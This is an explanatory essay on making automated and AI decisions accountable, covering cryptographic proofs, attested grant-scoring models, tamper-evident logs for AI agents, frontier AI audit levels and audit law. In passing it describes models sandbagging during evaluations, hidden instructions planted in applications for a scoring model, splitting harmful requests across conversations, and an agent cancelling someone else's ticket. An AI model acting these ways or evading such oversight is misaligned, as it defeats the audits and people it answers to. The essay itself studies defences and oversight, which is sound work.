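The court has to see the rule to do this, but a zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a common illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. Your friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You then say whether they have changed places. If the balls were identical, you would guess correctly half the time, so the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. Your friend becomes convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red. Many modern proofs use a hash instead of a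 friend to generate the questions, so a single file can convince anyone who checks it.

For a benefit refusal, the agency would make separate commitments to the rule, the household's data and the result. It would then prove that applying the rule to the data gives the result. The household could confirm that the agency used the same committed rule on it as on everyone else, without learning that the rule allows a 10% difference in income. An agency can also prove properties of the rule itself, such as that changing an applicant's sex would not have changed the result.

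An agency that picks households for inspection by lottery could quietly repeat the draw until it gets the names it wants. To prevent this, it can commit to a secret number before applications open and combine it with a number that each applicant chooses. Then neither side controls the draw, and a court can repeat it exactly.

Researchers have also designed such systems for government surveillance. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to secret surveillance orders, prove that they acted consistently with them, and jointly calculate public statistics. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* covers cases where both the rules and the records are secret.

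In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the law professor Pauline Kim responds to *Accountable Algorithms*, in which Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that technical tools could do more for fairness than insisting on transparency. Kim objects that the causes of bias often lie in society rather than in the code, so no such technique can guarantee that bias is absent. Robodebt supports a broader version of this objection. The Australian government could have committed to its averaging formula in 2015 and proved, for each debt, that it had applied the formula correctly, but the method would still have been unlawful.

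### Remote attestation for a grant evaluator

Zero-knowledge proofs are practical for a check that compares two numbers. But Kemal Bicakci, a computer scientist in Istanbul, writes in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) that they still require far too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. Bicakci therefore proposes remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running.

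The proposal concerns a public funding agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. Applicants who knew the scoring guide in detail could write for the model instead of doing better science. But a rejected applicant may reasonably want evidence that the agency used the approved model and guide, and that the model read the application they submitted.

1. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring guide, instructions and software, and puts the list in a public log.
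2. When a proposal arrives, the agency hashes the original file. It then strips out hidden text and other material that might contain instructions to the model, notes anything suspicious, and hashes the cleaned version.
3. A protected area of the processor loads the model and the guide. The processor encrypts this area's memory, so even the company that runs the computer can't read it. The chip hashes what it has loaded and signs the result together with a fresh number from the checker, which stops anyone from reusing an old signature.
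4. The model scores the proposal inside the protected area, which signs a bundle containing the scores, the time and all the hashes.
5. A human panel makes the funding decision. If the applicant appeals, an independent board can compare the bundle with the published list without seeing the model or the guide.

Bicakci acknowledges that a badly trained model with a silly scoring guide would pass every check. The board also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and hidden hardware flaws could allow forgery. The agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains the list of approved hashes, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to do so. The proposal is a design and includes no measurements of how much it would slow the model down or cost to run.

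It seems to leave another gap. Because a language model's answers can vary, an agency could score the same proposal five times and keep the bundle it liked best, which would still be genuine. One solution might be for the protected area to number its evaluations, so that the appeal board could ask what happened to the other four.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) apply hashes and trees to the actions of AI agents, and they have built and tested a prototype. For each action, the prototype records what the agent proposed, which safety rules checked the proposal, whether a person approved it, the command that ran, and what changed as a result. It also records the agent's sources, the software versions, and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, which the Singapore guidance recommends that developers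 log, partly because some suppliers may forbid customers to keep it.

The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch of, for example, 100 entries. It combines each tree's root with the code for the previous batch, so a missing batch leaves a visible break. It then publishes the result on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

To test the recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated a log of 10,000 artificial actions and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two entries. The table gives the share of attempts that each version detected.

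| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the final entry because no later entry contained its hash. The 90% figure depends on the choice of ten positions, since a chain of any length misses only changes to its final entry. None of the versions raised a false alarm. The last row matters most to outsiders, because a log with two versions passed every check when no root was published elsewhere.

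Recording an action took a median of about 48 millionths of a second and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 millionths and 272 bytes for a plain log. The blockchain costs depend on how often the recorder publishes a root. Publishing one every 100 actions costs about $6,885 per 100,000 actions on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. These dollar figures combine measured computation with assumed fees.

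Publishing less often saves money but leaves more of the log exposed, because an intruder who takes over the computer can rewrite anything the recorder hasn't yet published. At one action per second, publishing a root every 1,000 actions costs 23 cents on the cheaper network and leaves up to about 17 minutes of entries open to rewriting. Publishing one every 10 actions costs $22.95 and reduces that to 10 seconds. After the takeover, the intruder can also add false entries, which the recorder will protect in the same way as true ones.

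The mathematics almost guarantees perfect scores if the code is correct, so the scores are less impressive than they look. The study used real agents only to measure speed, and only on 38 actions from five programming tasks. In another test, a keyword search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant, while a search of the recorder's labelled fields returned only that one. A plain log is a weak baseline, but investigators would probably benefit from the labelled fields more often than from the cryptography.

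Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't compare the blockchain with cheaper ways of publishing a root. They accept that a public log or a timestamping service may be simpler when both sides already agree on whom to trust. A benefits agency is usually in that position. It could email the 32-byte root every night to the audit office, a university and a newspaper, and it's hard to see what a blockchain would add.

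### What never entered the log

The hashes, chains and trees described above protect a log's integrity, meaning that nobody has altered its entries since they were added. They don't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, so the tax office's misleading figure of €1,500 would pass every test. They also don't show that the log is complete, with every relevant event recorded. Incomplete audit data was part of what went wrong with the British Post Office's Horizon system.

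Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that completeness is not one of their goals. If an agent's action bypasses the recorder, the chain will still be consistent without it. They suggest that remote attestation could help by proving that unmodified software controls the route through which the agent uses its tools. The operator would still have to make sure the agent had no other route.

A benefits agency could include a signed receipt in each decision letter, with the decision's entry number and hash, much like the signed timestamp for a website certificate. If the agency couldn't prove that the entry was in its log, the household could use the receipt to prove that the agency had issued the decision and failed to record it.

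An outside group could also collect receipts to test the whole log. Suppose 1% of decisions are missing. Each randomly chosen receipt has a 99% chance of matching an entry, so the chance that all 300 match is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Therefore:

P(at least one gap) = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The total number of decisions hardly matters, so 300 receipts would be enough for a city or a large country. But the number needed rises quickly as omissions become rarer. For the same 95% chance of finding an omission, the group would need 59 receipts if 5% of decisions were missing, and 2,995 if 0.1% were. If an official removed only ten decisions out of 100,000, a sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of finding one. Each of the ten people affected could still find the omission by checking their own receipt.

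The calculation depends on the receipts being a random sample, which they probably wouldn't be. People who have moved, can't read the letter or are afraid of the agency are less likely to hand in a receipt, and an agency that wanted to hide decisions might well choose to hide theirs. If the people whose decisions are missing are only a tenth as likely as others to hand in a receipt, only about 0.1% of the collected receipts will be for missing decisions, and the chance of finding at least one among 300 drops from 95% to about 26%. The group would do better to draw names at random from another list, such as people who visited an advice centre, and ask them for their receipts.

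The law could also make logging a condition of a valid decision, which is roughly what Merkle Tree Certificates do for websites. A refusal would have no legal effect unless the letter contained proof that the refusal was in the log, so the agency would have a strong reason to record every refusal. This wouldn't cover decisions that never produce a letter, such as when software marks a household as a fraud risk and the agency quietly starts watching its bank account.

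## The view that independent examiners must be let in

A signed receipt can prove that the agency recorded the household's refusal, but somebody still has to check the record against the law. Some auditors, researchers and legislators argue that this person must come from outside the institution and that the institution should have to let them in. They usually mean access to the software, and often to files and staff.

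### What accountants require first

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) reproduces the main international standard for examining claims about anything other than past accounts, such as a claim to have complied with a law. The standard requires at least three parties: whoever is responsible for the matter, the examiner, and the people who will rely on the result. The examiner may accept the job only if she can measure the matter against suitable criteria, her readers can see those criteria, and she expects to get the evidence she needs. She must also be independent and competent, and put her conclusion in writing.

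American accountants follow a similar standard, AT-C 105. Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016) explains that it is based on ISAE 3000. American standard-setters proposed a revision in February 2026, but it would apply only from June 2029, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

If a condition is missing and the client can't fix it, the examiner must normally decline the audit. If a law requires the audit anyway, she may go ahead, but she can't say in her report that it followed the standard. A legislature can therefore require an audit that accountants wouldn't accept voluntarily.

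The table applies these conditions to the claim "this system refuses benefits lawfully".

| Condition | At the benefits agency | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parties | The agency makes the claim, an audit firm examines it, and claimants, the tribunal and parliament rely on the result | The agency and the firm settle the terms without asking any claimants |
| A responsible party | The head of the agency accepts responsibility for the whole process, including the supplier's code | The agency and the supplier each blame the other |
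| A measurable subject | Every refusal that involved version 4.2 of the income check | "This system" might or might not include the caseworker, and the software may change during the audit |
| Suitable criteria | The benefit regulations, and the laws on discrimination and fair procedure | The agency substitutes an easier test |
| Obtainable evidence | Case records, test results, staff, employers | The agency has deleted the logs, or the supplier won't share its own |
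| Independence and competence | A firm with no stake in the result, whose team understands both benefit law and software | The firm helped to design the income check and would be reviewing its own work |
| A written conclusion | A report that gives the claim, the criteria and the level of assurance | The public hears only that the system "passed" |

"Lawfully" looks like a good criterion, because ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria set by law are suitable unless there is some sign that they aren't. It is better than "we are an ethical company", an example from *Introduction to Sustainability Examination and Review Engagements* (2018), a guide by the American accountants' professional body, AICPA. Nobody can examine that claim until the company explains how it measures ethics.

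But the agency might prefer to test whether the software refused claims only when the tax figure was more than 10% above the declared income, and the household's refusal would pass that test. Under the standard, criteria are incomplete if they omit something that could affect readers' decisions, and this test omits whether the wages in the tax figure had stopped.

A more useful statement would be: "From 9 March to 30 June 2026, the agency refused claims on income grounds only where the household's actual income that month was above the legal limit." An examiner could pick refusals at random and ask employers when each job had ended. The examiner would probably find the statement false, because the deputy director had suspended the hand checks.

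An examiner could offer two levels of assurance, and a press release could describe either as a successful audit. For reasonable assurance, she does enough work to give an opinion that the claim she examined is right. For limited assurance, she does less, and reports only whether she came across anything that made her think it was wrong.

The agency might also refuse to make any claim. American accountants now have a procedure for such cases, called a direct examination, in which they measure the subject matter themselves. The client must still acknowledge responsibility for that subject matter (CPA Practice Advisor, 2020).

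For simple software like the income check, evidence is probably the condition most likely to fail, because the agency may never have kept the records. For general-purpose AI, criteria may be the bigger problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that no universally accepted criteria are yet detailed enough for auditing the most capable systems, so two competent examiners could disagree about whether the same model was safe without either having made a mistake.

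### What each kind of access shows

An examiner with black-box access can only put cases into a system and see what comes out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that a system's answers in a test will match how it behaves in practice, whatever is going on inside. For example, the expert who reran past benefit claims with a different country of birth didn't need to understand the code.

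Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had already argued for more access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They recommended "white-box" access to a model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documents and the results of internal tests. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an audit needs stronger access.

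It has since become harder to assume that a capable model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues warn that models may deliberately underperform during tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and they expect the risk to grow. The examiner may also be testing a version with different filters or instructions from the one customers use. Even an honest test of the public product reveals little about the worst case. An examiner who sees a chatbot refuse every request for help with a weapon still won't know what the model could do if somebody got past its safeguards. She needs a version with the safeguards removed to find out.

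An examiner with access to a model's internals can answer some of these questions. Suppose a language model replies "approve" to two benefit claims. If the examiner can see the model's probabilities, she may find that it rated "approve" at 99% for one claim and 51% for the other, a difference she couldn't see from the replies alone. If she has the model itself, she can train it a little further to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show, or check its internal activity for signs that it is performing below its ability.

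But she could inspect every line of the income check without learning that the deputy director had suspended the hand checks. She would find that in the agency's documents, or a caseworker might tell her. Interviews can also bring out things nobody wrote down, such as a target for agreeing with the software. In the household's case, one conversation with a caseworker might be more useful than complete access to the code. The access an examiner needs depends on what she is trying to find out, and she often doesn't know that until halfway through the examination.

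### Examiners nobody invited

Companies tend to give the best access to examiners they have chosen. Raji and colleagues focused more on outsiders whom nobody hired, such as journalists and researchers who act for people a system may have harmed. These outsiders choose their own questions, but a company can close their accounts or threaten to sue them. After looking at how audits work in fields such as finance and health, Raji and colleagues argued that the law should give outside auditors access and protection. They didn't expect audits alone to make anyone accountable, because much also depends on who supervises the auditors and what happens after an audit.

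Brundage and colleagues support a version of this protection, known as a safe harbour. It would shield people who test systems in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions if they report problems responsibly and don't misuse what they find. Developers could promise much of this on their websites now, as many companies already do for people who report security flaws.

Brundage and colleagues mainly have more cooperative audits in mind. The auditor works closely with the company, which can correct factual errors and may fix problems before the report comes out. This probably gets more problems fixed, but it also gives the company some influence over what the auditor examines. Such an auditor might never ask the household's question about a job that ended in December. An outsider who started from the household's complaint would ask it on the first day, but might then wait months for the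 records.

### Auditing the company

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims, and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors have deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" means general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

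They want auditors to examine the whole company because an audit can be right about one model and still give a misleading picture of the developer. They call this an abstraction error. A company may control its public chatbot well but not an internal research model with wider permissions. An audited model can also become riskier the day after the audit if someone connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter.

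A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a harmful request in a single conversation but help with it piece by piece across several. A company can guard its public service but leave the model's files exposed, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

Auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. Training a large model takes enormous computing power, so if the company can't account for a large share of its computing, it may have poor records or may have trained something it hasn't mentioned. Management records help auditors judge how far to trust the other evidence by showing, for example, who wrote a safety document and what would have happened to them if it had delayed a release.

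### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so an auditor could in principle conclude at a very high AAL that a company's safeguards are terrible. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can establish | What she can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
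| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled testing to find; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff from several departments | Whether the company followed its policies in the areas examined; whether it picked only favourable test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed models; sophisticated fraud |
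| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full internals of all models; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

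These levels are for AI developers, but the benefits agency's waiver shows how they differ. At AAL-1, an examiner would read the approval for version 4.2, see that it required hand checks, and probably take the agency's word that staff did them. At AAL-2, she would talk to caseworkers and read a sample of decisions, which would give her a good chance of finding the waiver. At AAL-3, she could see it soon after the deputy director signed it. AAL-4 is for an agency that might also forge the record.

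Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, given investment in methods and in protecting secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they were very uncertain about both. AAL-4, the highest level, borrows from arms control, and they suggest governments might one day need it to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

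Practice fell far short of this standard in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and developers took part voluntarily, under confidential contracts. Tests usually assessed a model at a single point in time and rarely looked at how the company made decisions. Reports often left out the methods and sometimes the evaluator's name.

Some examples were better. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems that developers fixed before releasing the models. This is reasonable evidence that outside testing can find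 problems developers miss, though these developers had agreed to the tests and were presumably among the more willing.

Brundage and colleagues admit that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields, because the auditor relies so heavily on what the company tells her. Under ISAE 3000, a standard accountants use, an examiner who can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. A developer that doesn't want to open its files could avoid this problem by ordering an AAL-1 audit from the start, and readers would have to know what "AAL-1" meant to recognize the audit's limits.

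Conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or drop to a lower status when one of them changes significantly. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should count. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI systems and might do more testing if governments adopted it. That is a reason to look carefully at the recommended minimum, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

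### What the law requires

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. The auditors assess whether the company has met its duties under the Act and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, they recommend changes, and the company has a month to set out what it will do and to justify anything it won't. ChatGPT is now on the list of the largest services, so OpenAI will have to arrange these audits for it.

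Cooley (2026) compares these audits with the ones in SB 315, an Illinois law on AI developers signed in July 2026. New York City already requires bias audits of some hiring software, but SB 315 is the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

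The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. A company that qualifies after that has 90 days before the duty begins, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each year, the auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls for compliance. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to a short guide by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. The law also has rules on the auditor's access and on keeping the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

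Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is about the price of one AAL-2 audit, and 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold. The penalty may therefore matter less than the risk that customers and journalists will read a bad report.

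California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) describes both as very similar to the Illinois law apart from the audits. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. They must also publish reports about their models, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. An outsider can read the framework and notice promises that look weak, but has to take the company's word that it kept them.

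The Illinois audits should help with that, but their criteria are a weakness, because much of what the auditor checks is whether the developer followed a framework that the developer wrote. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require companies to have policies of some kind. A company that promised little could therefore get an excellent report by keeping its promises. Under ISAE 3000, examiners are supposed to consider who selected the criteria before they accept a job, and the job is considered more likely to make sense if the people relying on the result helped choose them.

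SB 315 could still change what developers write down. An auditor can test almost nothing in a framework with wording such as "appropriate" precautions. Having to sign a conclusion every year gives the auditor good reason to ask for something more definite, though a cautious company might respond by promising less.

### Secrets, security and scarce experts

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A rival could use details of how a company trains its models, and one audit firm might work for several rivals at once. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and people they hire to break into their systems. In a merger, a "clean team" may study both companies' confidential figures, but its members stay out of decisions where the figures would give someone an unfair advantage. Someone auditing an AI company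 could read the most sensitive documents at its offices and take nothing away. The company's board would get the full report, and the public a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair.

This answers the objection fairly well for documents. But a secret can be what outsiders most need to see. If the benefits agency's supplier treats the 10% rule as a trade secret, an auditor may know why the household lost its benefit but be unable to disclose the reason.

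Security is harder, because a stolen model is worth a great deal and each additional person with access could leak it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on the company's equipment, inside a secure environment where they can run tests but can't copy the model. The environment should also keep the company from seeing the auditor's questions, which it could use to train its next model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, which uses protected areas of a chip to keep the model secret from the tester and the questions secret from the developer. The approach is promising, but they have used it only on small systems that aren't in production, so it may not yet work for the largest models.

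The shortage of experts may be the most serious of these practical problems. An audit team needs people who understand AI models, computer security and, for some risks, subjects such as biology. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI own shares in the companies they would be auditing. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They would still let someone who had recently left a developer help with a narrow technical question. They also suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the skills, and creating an accreditation scheme with separate qualifications for areas such as cybersecurity.

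Bringing in specialists doesn't reduce the lead auditor's responsibility. ISAE 3000 treats assurance as a skill separate from knowledge of the subject, and requires the lead auditor to have both. An accountant can hire a machine-learning expert, but she has to understand the field well enough to judge the expert's work. An AI researcher may be very good at breaking models but not know how to plan an examination or decide when the evidence is sufficient.

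Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under a public-interest body that sets standards, inspects their work and can withdraw their accreditation. The United States created a body like this for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Employing auditors directly in government would avoid some conflicts of interest, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to have all the power over AI oversight. They also want to find ways of paying private auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit, which has long been a problem in other industries.

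Lawsuits could make the shortage worse. An audit firm is usually tiny compared with an AI developer, and a developer whose share price falls after a bad report might sue. The firm could reasonably turn down the riskiest companies, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues would extend the safe harbour to auditors who follow good practice, but they warn against making it too broad. If the law protected both the developer and the auditor, a person harmed by something the audit should have caught might have nobody to sue.

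## The view that being observed is not the same as being answerable

An audit of the benefits agency could succeed and still leave the household without its money. Suppose the examiner finds the waiver, concludes that the agency refused claims unlawfully, and publishes her report. The head of the agency thanks her and promises to study the findings. The refusals still stand unless somebody has the power to reverse them and uses it.

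Sceptics think much of the work on logs, cryptographic proofs and auditors' access neglects this problem. With better records, outsiders learn more about a decision but gain no say in it. Some also think observation can do harm, because an institution that keeps excellent records may look accountable when it isn't.

### Learning to look auditable

The best-known version of this argument comes from Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE). *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999; first published 1997) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. According to LSE, governments had moved away from direct control towards regulators and organisations' own internal checks. Auditors then needed something to inspect. They can't easily observe whether a school teaches well, for example, but they can examine its performance figures.

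Verma and colleagues quote Power's description of an audit as "an active process of making things auditable". On this account, an organisation introduces measures so that outsiders can inspect it, and then starts to run itself by those measures. Power argues that the consequences are often unintended and dysfunctional.

In *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, the anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026) describe how schools, universities and charities in Britain had to prepare for external auditors by creating paper trails, records and minutes. Shore and Wright felt that what auditors measured, such as efficiency savings, was taking them away from teaching, research and looking after students.

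The same could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose auditors test whether a person reviewed each refusal. The agency adds a "reviewed" button, caseworkers press it, and the auditors find full compliance. If the auditors then ask for at least a minute per file, a caseworker can leave the file open while she answers an email. Each change improves the records without correcting the software, which still counts wages from a job that ended in December.

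An audit standard can encourage observation without accountability. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of software that forensic laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. According to the paper, an audit can arguably comply with the relevant standard without achieving what the standard's writers wanted. The result may be "audit washing", in which an inadequate audit makes an inadequate system look credible.

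*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics found in *The Audit Society*. The book concentrated on Britain, its cases tended to be ones where auditing had already had the effects it described, and it didn't explain how those effects persist. The second weakness is the most serious here, because cases chosen this way can't show how often audits go wrong. Field experiments, such as one on pollution audits in Gujarat, are better evidence on that.

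Power has since proposed an answer to the third. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) argues that keeping an audit trail disposes people to go on producing accounts that an auditor can check, so auditing keeps expanding even though academics and practitioners criticise it. Power also concludes that auditing doesn't inherently undermine what an organisation values and may strengthen it, which is a much milder view than that audits are only for show.

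### Seeing a system without controlling it

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) reject the assumption that anyone who can see a system can also understand and govern it. They describe ten limits on using transparency to hold software to account, and ask whether opening a "black box" would be enough even if it were possible.

Understanding and control can each be missing without the other. A company could publish every number inside a large language model, and readers still couldn't tell why the model approved one claim and refused another. The agency's income check, by contrast, compares two figures, so the household could understand it in a minute, but understanding it wouldn't restore the benefit.

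Defenders of transparency can fairly object that few of them thought it was enough for accountability. Bovens, for one, had already distinguished the two. But a law may grant only transparency. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, for example, gives people a right to an explanation but not to a different decision.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) accepts that accountability must include sanctions. Yet in the auditing process it describes, the sanction stage is "audit advocacy", in which auditors tell an audience what they found and hope this leads to change. That can work on a company that cares about its reputation, but the people a benefits agency refuses can't go to a competitor.

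### What outsiders can learn about AI agents

AI agents make this problem harder because people use them so that they don't have to watch each step. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this the reduced-supervision paradox. As people watch less, accountability depends more on the software around the agent, which sets its permissions, records its actions and determines when it must stop.

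Shi and DiFranzo, computer scientists at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, wanted to know how much of that software an outsider could reconstruct from public documents. They collected 63 documents released since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One researcher then judged how clearly each document described a series of functions. The table gives the results for six of these functions.

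| Function | What counted as clearly visible | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The tools, files or outside systems through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring traces | A history of the agent's steps, beyond a display of the final result | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoint placement | A pause or review before an action with serious consequences | 6 | 40 | 16 |
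| Independent validation | A checker separate from the agent, or one using different evidence | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery | A way to undo, pause or compensate for an action, beyond trying the task again | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| Route to challenge | A way for a person to dispute an action and get a review or remedy | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Checkpoints, validation and recovery each have a total of 62, because one document had no use for the function.

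Many documents were marked "partial" because they mentioned human review or rollback without explaining when the review took place or which effects someone could undo. The only clear way to challenge a decision came from a general framework for designing AI that people can contest, which didn't concern any particular agent.

Suppose one of two passengers on an airline booking asks an AI agent to change it, and the agent cancels the other's non-refundable ticket. The log may contain every request the agent sent to the airline, but the passenger who lost the seat never used the agent, can't open the log, and may not know that an agent was involved. Shi and DiFranzo argue that in such cases observability can become a substitute for accountability. The operator can point to a complete log, while the people affected have to prove the mistake after it is too late to stop it.

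The study measured what is publicly visible, and Shi and DiFranzo note that systems may contain controls the documents don't mention. The airline, for example, might have a good complaints desk that engineers wouldn't think to describe in a paper about agents.

The selection of documents also exaggerates the contrast. Eligible documents had to describe at least one mechanism connecting the agent's model to the outside world, which favored tool use. A research paper on fixing software bugs also has little reason to set out an appeals procedure. Among the 17 other documents, traces were clear in 9, checkpoints in 1 and recovery in none. This shows the same contrast, but the sample is small. No second researcher checked the judgments, and with so many partial cases, another reader might have counted quite differently.

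Even so, the gap between 37 and 2 is too large for a few disputed judgments to explain. Someone who wants to know how to reverse an agent's action probably won't find out from the public literature, even if operators have procedures for it.

### Who gets watched

Records also affect the people who make them. In the 1990s, Philip Agre used the word "capture" for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. An organisation decides which parts of the work to record, then changes the work to produce those records, and its staff adjust to being recorded. Chappidi and colleagues build on Agre's work and call this process "accountability capture" when the records are meant to help somebody hold the organisation to account.

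One example offered for the view that being observed is not the same as being answerable is office attendance. Some employers count how often staff tap their cards at the door, and some staff respond by tapping in and leaving soon afterwards, a practice known as coffee badging. Amazon then redefined a visit as at least two hours, which meant tracking when people left as well.

To see whether this happens more widely, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 people with experience in software development through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They surveyed 100 of these people, who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. The respondents lived in 21 countries, and most had five years' experience or less.

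Of the respondents, 47% said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. One mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Twenty-three said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of information to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. A tamper-evident log would have exposed both changes, but it wouldn't have helped with staff who entered information late or left it out.

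The same survey has more encouraging results. Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were positive, and some said colleagues had become more careful. All of this is second-hand, since respondents were describing their colleagues, and much of it concerns ordinary business records. While 74% said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve its systems, only 31% mentioned legal or regulatory compliance, and 11% said an outside body had ever queried the records. The survey is good evidence that these side effects occur, but its percentages may not apply to a benefits agency preparing for a tribunal.

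Surveillance is likely to fall mostly on junior staff. Software can automatically log a caseworker's clicks and the 18 seconds she spends, but the deputy director's reasons for suspending the hand checks enter the record only if somebody types them in. An agency could therefore have a minute-by-minute account of its least powerful employees and very little about the people who gave them instructions. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) sees a wider trend of blurring boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance.

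Keeping less data can make a system harder to assess. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force that deleted the images of people its face recognition system didn't match. This protected those people's privacy, but it also made it harder to tell whether the system was fair.

### What sceptics would do instead

If observation gives outsiders so little power, lawmakers could give them power directly by making the agency pay for its mistakes, requiring it to prove its case, letting people appeal, or banning some uses of software.

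Liability gives an agency a financial reason to prevent mistakes. In an invented example, a hand check costs the agency €15 in staff time, and without the checks one claim in 50 would end in a wrongful refusal that costs the household €2,000. If the agency never has to compensate anyone, it saves €15 a claim by suspending the checks. If it had to compensate every household it wronged, it would pay an average of €40 a claim to save that €15, and the deputy director would have a good reason not to sign the waiver.

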